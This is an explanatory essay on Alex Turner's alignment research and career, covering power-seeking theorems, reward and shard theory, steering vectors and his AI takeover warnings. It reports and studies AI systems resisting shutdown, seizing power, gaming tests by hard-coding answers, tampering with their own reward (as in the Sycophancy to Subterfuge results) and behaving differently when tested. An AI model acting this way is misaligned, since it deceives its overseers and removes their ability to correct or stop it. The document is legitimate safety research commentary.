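Filan pointed out that one party can gain power without another losing it. For example, if he invents a computer and sells copies, both he and his customers can do more. Turner described preliminary work by Jacob Stavrianos, whom he had supervised, on games in which the players' payoffs add up to a constant. In these games, the players' total power is at least that constant, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

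Turner illustrated this with two bad chess players. Each could win by playing perfectly, because the other plays so badly. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, each player has a power of 1 and their total is 2, although the payoffs always add up to 1. As they improve, the total falls to 1. Filan found it odd that everyone is powerful as long as everyone plays badly. He thought real gains in power come more often from new technology than from other people's mistakes.

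Turner had no formal result for such cases. He expected that people already compete so hard for power that there is no easy way to gain it, such as a trick for becoming president in a week, so an AI would mostly have to take it from them. He added that several AIs might all prefer a plan that benefits everyone and still grab power destructively because they don't trust each other. Filan suggested that parties might first increase their power together, then fight over how to divide it once no joint gains remained.

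Edouard Harris later tested a version of this question. According to Towards Data Science, he first let a simulated "human" learn the best way to collect rewards in a maze, then froze its behaviour and added an "AI" that could optimise against both the maze and the human. The freezing represents the idea that an AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still. Even when the two agents had independent goals, they ended up competing over instrumental ones. This goes beyond the constant-sum result, because the goals themselves did not require conflict. But the simulated human could not adapt, bargain or retaliate, so the experiments leave out much of what keeps people from taking one another's power.

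### The best case for Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that AI systems need not want to survive, because evolution did not shape them and nobody has to build the drive in. Turner did not accept this argument, since his theorems assume no such drive and derive an incentive to survive from the structure of the environment. But he offered Filan an argument for the same conclusion that he considered better, though still not very convincing. Developers might train general agents on tasks that require cooperation, and the agents might acquire a strong cooperative drive. Their other goals might stay narrow, so that they respond to situations in a sophisticated way, as a thermostat responds to temperature, without trying to reshape the world.

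### The Towards Data Science episode

By January 2022 the paper had a larger audience. Towards Data Science's *Alex Turner* (2022) presents it as possibly the first solid quantitative study of power-seeking in advanced AI. The episode description says some people fear that AI could displace humanity, while others think such fears treat machines too much like people, and it cites the paper as evidence for the first view. According to the chapter list, Jeremie Harris and Turner spent about four minutes discussing how to relax the paper's assumptions, six on objections to it and over seven on a broader sense of optimisation.

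The description goes further than Turner did in his interview with Filan. It says that highly capable systems should be expected to seek power by default, for example by resisting shutdown and repurposing resources. The theorems support the shutdown example for optimal agents under the stated conditions. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources.

### Beyond optimal agents

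Turner had told Filan that he was working on a version that did not need optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability, which means that changing a decision-maker's settings, such as its reward function, can change the outcome it brings about. Suppose every setting that leads to outcome A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and none of these rearrangements coincide. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the robot's building, n is 3, so 18 goals lead to B and 6 lead to A.

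The theorem covers agents that maximise reward and some that learn by trial and error. It also covers an agent that picks its ending at random, because more of the endings lie on one side. It does not cover a Pac-Man agent that runs into the ghost under every setting.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward can't retarget it to another room. Suppose a better algorithm can reach three more rooms. The first room contains a key, and one of the others contains a sword. If the agent stays in the first room because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping their values sends it after the sword. This part of the argument is only semi-formal. They speculate that more capable algorithms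 are generally more retargetable, so power-seeking would become more common as training improves.

The 2022 theorem still counts settings, and people do not choose settings at random. The earlier paper acknowledges in a footnote that some rearrangements of a goal may be much more likely than others. A developer who chooses carefully might pick a safe setting even if the vast majority are unsafe. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases where the results are no cause for concern, such as an AI that already shares human interests, and they note that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent wants.

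### Outside criticism

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence. The means that Bostrom lists as useful for many goals include survival, resources, better technology and keeping one's goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational.

Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Turner makes much the same point with his teleporter example. Gallow also criticises formal work, including Turner's, for studying "small world" decisions, in which the agent cares only about some features of the result. In the real world, an agent that loves calculating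 pi might not want to stop to seize resources, even if they would help it calculate more later.

Once agents can care about such things, Gallow finds that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options in a one-off choice. Over a series of choices, he still finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later. His example is an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It will probably wait, because taking leads to only one prize and waiting can lead to many. The same reasoning applies to the fork with one room on the left and three on the right, so Gallow's result supports the core of Turner's.

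Gallow objects to calling this a bias towards power or survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger. A defender of Turner could fairly reply that survival rarely leaves an agent with no further choices, as the safe option does here. But this reply accepts Gallow's point that the details of the situation decide whether keeping options open means staying alive. Gallow adds that an agent can be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

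Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's own desires, which he considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

Other philosophers have asked how much the theorems imply about catastrophe. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines both of Turner's papers on this question. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as states seek power without wiping out all their competitors. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But Tarsney thinks the claim may predict little, because an agent cannot always rank its options by how much power they bring. He expects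 it to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

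## 2022 to 2026: reward, shard theory and public warnings

In both early interviews, Turner treated a reward function as an agent's goal, as reinforcement learning textbooks usually do, but he stopped believing this within months of the second interview.

On AXRP in 2021, Turner had already told Filan that objective maximisation seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from a transformative AI, because under most rules the outcome a maximiser ranks highest involves taking power. He also knew then that training could miss its target, but in 2022 he went further and argued that reward was not a target in the first place.

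### What reward does to a trained agent

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), an essay that grew out of conversations with Pope, Turner describes someone eating pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in her brain. A process called credit assignment then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. She had thought that it would be fun to see her friends, that the pizza shop was close, and that the slice in front of her was hers to eat. None of these thoughts was about reward, so although the reward makes her more likely to go out for pizza, it doesn't automatically make her want reward.

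The essay is mainly about policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that work in a similar way. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, adjusts a network's parameters θ after an action:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to action a in situation s, and the ∇ term is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. G is the reward that followed, and α is the step size. Reward appears only as a multiplier that sets how strongly training reinforces what the agent just did, and the agent never needs to observe it.

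Suppose a robot picks up a piece of trash half the time and rolls past it the other half, and a single parameter sets that probability. If α and the reward are both 1, and the probability follows the usual S-shaped curve, one rewarded pick-up raises it from 50% to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%. The robot might have earned much more by pressing the button its trainer uses to issue rewards. But it has never pressed the button, so these updates have not made it more likely to do so.

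Turner then supposes that the robot learns what the button does, and asks why the robot would want to press it. Training has strengthened its habits of noticing trash and grabbing it, so it will judge pressing the button by what it now cares about. If it is intelligent, it will foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that the trash would stay on the floor. Pope added, in a point Turner put in a footnote, that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. Pope called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. So people and the robot could still come into conflict over the button, for the kind of reason Turner had studied in his theorems.

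Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably skip the task and take the reward rather than do the task for no reward. He did not expect reinforcement learning to generally produce such agents. He also concluded that a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement, not a measure of how good different outcomes are, and that designers should ask what kind of thinking it will build up in the agent.

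### Objections to the argument

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach the policy that collects the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours, so a huge reward far away eventually raises the value of every state that leads to it. Turner pointed out that if this guarantee applied to people, they would have to travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. The guarantee depends on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action, which would soon destroy a robot.

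Another objection is that training selects agents that score well, so it should favour agents that want a high score. Turner replied that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without making them aim at it. He also imagined an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object in its environment. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. This is a good answer to the claim that selection guarantees a reward optimizer. It is less reassuring about safety, because an agent that seeks red objects would also have a goal its designers didn't intend.

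A third objection was that a robot might press the button by accident while exploring, and that training would then make it more likely to press it again. Turner advised trainers to keep the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

It is harder to settle how many kinds of AI the argument covers. Turner accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, would kill people and then feed itself reward forever, but he thought no real training process led to anything like it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* starts from a dispute between Turner and the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner had not ruled this out for every design, and he suspected that it depends on how much of an agent's decision-making comes from searching through options while it runs. An agent that searches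 for the action with the highest predicted reward is close to a reward optimizer by construction, so he and Gwern may disagree mostly about how common such agents will be.

### The power-seeking papers in hindsight

Turner warned readers in 2022 that any reasoning based on the reward-optimization premise was suspect until someone supported it in another way. This clearly applied to his own theorems, which count the reward functions for which gaining power is optimal. If the reward function used in training is not what the trained agent wants, the count doesn't show how many trained agents would want power. The proofs are still correct, but they describe optimal policies, and nobody has shown that training leads to those.

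In October 2024, Turner wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis and thought the definitions captured something real. But he also wrote that the papers embodied a "brash, loud confusion" typical around 2018 of LessWrong, the main online forum for alignment research. He sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies help predict whether reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking.

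He made the complaint about both power-seeking papers, though it seems to apply less to the second. Its theorem about retargetable decision-makers requires only that changing a setting changes the outcome. A reward function can be such a setting even if the trained agent never comes to want reward.

Turner still accepted instrumental convergence. In the 2022 essay, he used it to argue that an agent with almost any values has a reason not to turn itself into a reward addict, because it would then stop acting on those values. His work on side effects also did not depend on agents wanting their reward. When he suggested in 2024 that AUP might help train cautious language-model agents, he wrote of "chiseling that behavior into the AI", the same way he had come to describe reward in general.

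### Models that game their rewards

By 2025, language models trained with reinforcement learning were often exploiting flaws in their tasks. For example, a model asked to write a function that passes a set of tests might hard-code the expected answers. Many people call this reward hacking, and some asked Turner whether it had proved him wrong. He had almost agreed, and had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions were wrong.

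In a follow-up essay, Turner instead argued that the term covers two things. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, as in the hard-coded answers. Reward optimization means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. His 2022 essay was about reward optimization, but almost everything people had observed was specification gaming. He agreed that specification gaming was common in leading models, and said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, cut corners more than any other deployed model he had used.

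Turner's main evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. This counts against the idea that training with rewards automatically produces a model that will seize reward whenever it can. It is weaker evidence about motives in ordinary tasks, because a model that hard-codes answers to get reward produces the same code as one that does so out of a trained habit of passing tests.

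Turner acknowledged that a model that writes in its reasoning that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying how AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. He did not think anyone had a reliable test to tell these apart. The evidence is therefore compatible with his prediction but doesn't strongly confirm it, and a customer whose software doesn't work has much the same problem whatever the model's motive.

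He did withdraw one argument from 2022, which assumed that an agent starting reinforcement learning would not yet have any thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. He had likened the worry that agents would care about reward to asking why a robot that puts trash away in a blue room doesn't come to care about blue walls. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. If it already has thoughts about reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen them by the process he had described. He had mostly been picturing robots, and he acknowledged in the original essay that he had not analysed models that start from language.

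For this reason and two others, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs pursue reward, and may act on it once they see themselves as smart AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. He says he would be proved wrong by a published result in which a model chooses reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The model must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. A model could be dangerous well before it met this demanding standard.

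### Shard theory

Between February and December 2022, Turner and Pope worked out an explanation of what goals an agent learns if training doesn't give it its reward function as a goal. They proposed that a trained network first detects features of its situation, and that different parts of the network, which they called shards, then make different actions more likely depending on which features are present. The shards active at the time together determine what the agent does.

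Turner gives the example of a friend called Bill. Most people care more about someone they can see. If a person has a fixed goal that includes Bill's welfare, it is unclear why Bill should matter less when he is in another room. According to shard theory, the person developed the habit of caring for Bill mostly while he was around. Seeing him resembles the situations in which the habit formed, so the shard for caring about Bill is more likely to activate. When he is out of sight, other shards, such as those for finishing work or getting sleep, have more influence.

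Shard theory changed Turner's view of how precisely developers need to get an AI's values right. In 2021 he had wanted to explain why a slightly wrong goal could kill everyone. If an AI has many motivations, some concern for people can influence its decisions even when the mixture is imperfect, and stronger concern will have more influence. Turner called this "a game of inches". This depends on the mixture surviving as the AI becomes more capable. If one shard could suppress the rest, or if the AI reorganised itself around a single aim, a slightly wrong goal could again be fatal.

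### Filan's questions to Pope

Filan discussed shard theory with Pope in episode 22 of AXRP. Pope argued that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the one people go through. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the visible image more accurately, but a painter working by hand may also reproduce the brush texture or the smell of the paint, even if nobody listed those as important. Pope was most worried about the parts of human values that nobody would think to list.

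Filan replied that a good camera is much easier to get than the ability to paint, and gives finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy failed there. The camera would represent a way of building intelligent agents without deep learning, and he said no such method was close to working. He was comfortable saying that human learning also relies mainly on minimising prediction errors and on reward signals, so the painter's method was already available.

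Filan then asked why researchers shouldn't look for a method that gets an AI to pursue whatever a person wants. The person would still have all her desires, so the designers would be less likely to leave one out. Pope doubted that such a method existed. In his view, the goals of neural networks come more or less exclusively from learning and need not match what the designers optimised. For example, developers trained GPT-4 to minimise its errors in predicting text, but he did not think this was its goal. He was also sceptical of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, because he thought people had arrived at it by introspection.

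Filan objected that if brains learn in much the same way as AI systems, introspection should be a fairly good way to study AI. Pope answered that systems trained this way are poor at introspection, and that GPT-4 was even worse at it than people. People who introspect also observe only what their brains are doing at that moment, not the years of learning that shaped those brains. Their reports are still evidence about how they think, but nobody should take them literally.

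This is a reasonable answer about introspection, but Pope's doubts about steering an AI towards a chosen goal have held up less well. Turner later wrote that corrigibility and alignment seemed much easier than he had thought in mid-2022. He pointed in particular to the discovery that training models to follow instructions generalises a long way. Such training is closer to the method Filan described than to raising an AI like a person.

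In October 2024, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct. But he and Pope had underestimated how much work it would take to explain their starting intuitions, and had never got far into the more interesting parts. He wished he had stated his claims as separate propositions, which would have made them easier to criticise and his own mistakes easier to spot. He also thought "shard frame" would have been a better name, though he hoped to supervise work on a formal theory. He found the approach less natural for chatbots, because it is harder to say what the shards of a model like Google's Gemini would be.

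### From arguments to experiments

Turner switched to experiments at the end of 2022 because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was also emotionally tired of arguing on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, a co-author of the first power-seeking paper, had persuaded him that arguing online achieved little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and then tell them about shard theory when they asked how he had done it.

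He and his collaborators began with a small network trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse seemed torn between the cheese and the right side of the maze. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, recorded its internal activity each time, and took the difference:

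cheese vector = activity with cheese − activity without cheese

When Turner and his colleagues subtracted this vector while the network was running, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the right side. They could also attract the mouse to a chosen place by changing a single number halfway through the network. They had expected to find several goals that depended on the situation, and the subtraction result fits this well, since removing one attraction left the other working. But a mouse in a maze has few possible goals, so the result gives only modest support to a theory about people and advanced AI.

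After seeing the vector work on only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% probability that the technique would be a big deal for language models. He and his students then applied it to GPT-2-XL, an early language model, using pairs of prompts:

new activity = old activity + c × (activity for "Love" − activity for "Hate")

The number c sets the strength of the effect. The method needs no further training and works with a single pair of prompts. On later models, including LLaMA-3, it achieved the best results at the time for making negative text positive and for reducing toxic language. Dozens of papers followed. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with steering but failed. Critch's advice worked for the technique, but researchers can use it without accepting shard theory.

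Turner's later work at Google DeepMind also moved away from the search for a correct objective. He worked until September 2025 on consistency training, in which a model learns to answer a prompt as if a distracting cue were missing. For example, if a user says that an expert favours the wrong answer to a sum, the model learns from the reply it gave to the sum alone. This training made models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, less likely to flatter users and to answer disguised harmful requests.

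### Leaving Google DeepMind

Turner joined Google DeepMind in November 2023. In early May 2026 the Pentagon confirmed an agreement with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI for what it called lawful operational use of their AI. Turner resigned over Google's part in it and published his reasons on 15 July. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner objected that the contract did not restrict the use of Google's AI for killer robots or mass surveillance, and considered its terms even weaker than OpenAI's.

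Turner had spent months trying to prevent this. He persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but did not believe that Dean used his wider influence to stop Google's own deal. He also sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. According to Turner, experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, but Google passed it to senior policy staff, who did not act on it before the company signed. He said that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign.

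In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner also records Hassabis's position that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Both men could be right about the wording, since a company can keep its principles and still sign a contract that doesn't enforce them. Turner's account of the private assurances and of what happened to his proposal gives only his side, though his decision not to join a competitor makes a financial motive less likely. Kanchwala quotes him as saying he had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed.

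The dispute was about how governments use AI and had little to do with his research on the goals of AI systems. It did resemble the worry about impact measures that he had described to Filan in 2021, when he expected competing firms to loosen a safety setting that each controlled. In 2026 he complained that companies and powerful people had broken their ethical promises under pressure.

### One in three

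Turner's public warnings became much more specific that autumn. In a Guardian opinion essay on 14 September, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. EconoTimes reports that he gave the same figure at NDTV's summit on 23 October for the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years. These claims differ because an AI could take control without killing everyone, and the passage in the Guardian essay gave no time limit.

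He said the estimate was an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety, not on a formal model. "It depends on what we do next," he said at the summit. He proposed slowing only the largest training runs at the leading companies, because researchers may struggle to predict what those runs will produce or to keep the resulting systems doing what people intend. Smaller labs and businesses, including an Indian start-up that makes an assistant for farmers, could carry on.

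The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) gives more of his reasons in a report from the same day. He accused the big AI companies of hiding the truth about their products' risks, as tobacco and oil companies had. He worried that some researchers now use one AI to check another's work instead of checking it themselves, and that AI systems may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. He also compared AI agents to gig workers, who receive a task and get on with it, and warned that an agent may reach its goal in a way its makers never imagined. Such behavior is close to specification gaming and doesn't require the agent to want reward.

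Turner gave Filan no such probability in 2021, and the odds he had published by then were about whether AUP would work. The interviews therefore don't show whether his estimate has risen. He put the danger at one in three even though he had come to think that alignment was technically easier than he once believed. The reasons he gave in October were mostly about how fast companies are building these systems and how poorly people understand and supervise them. The figure does not come from his theorems.
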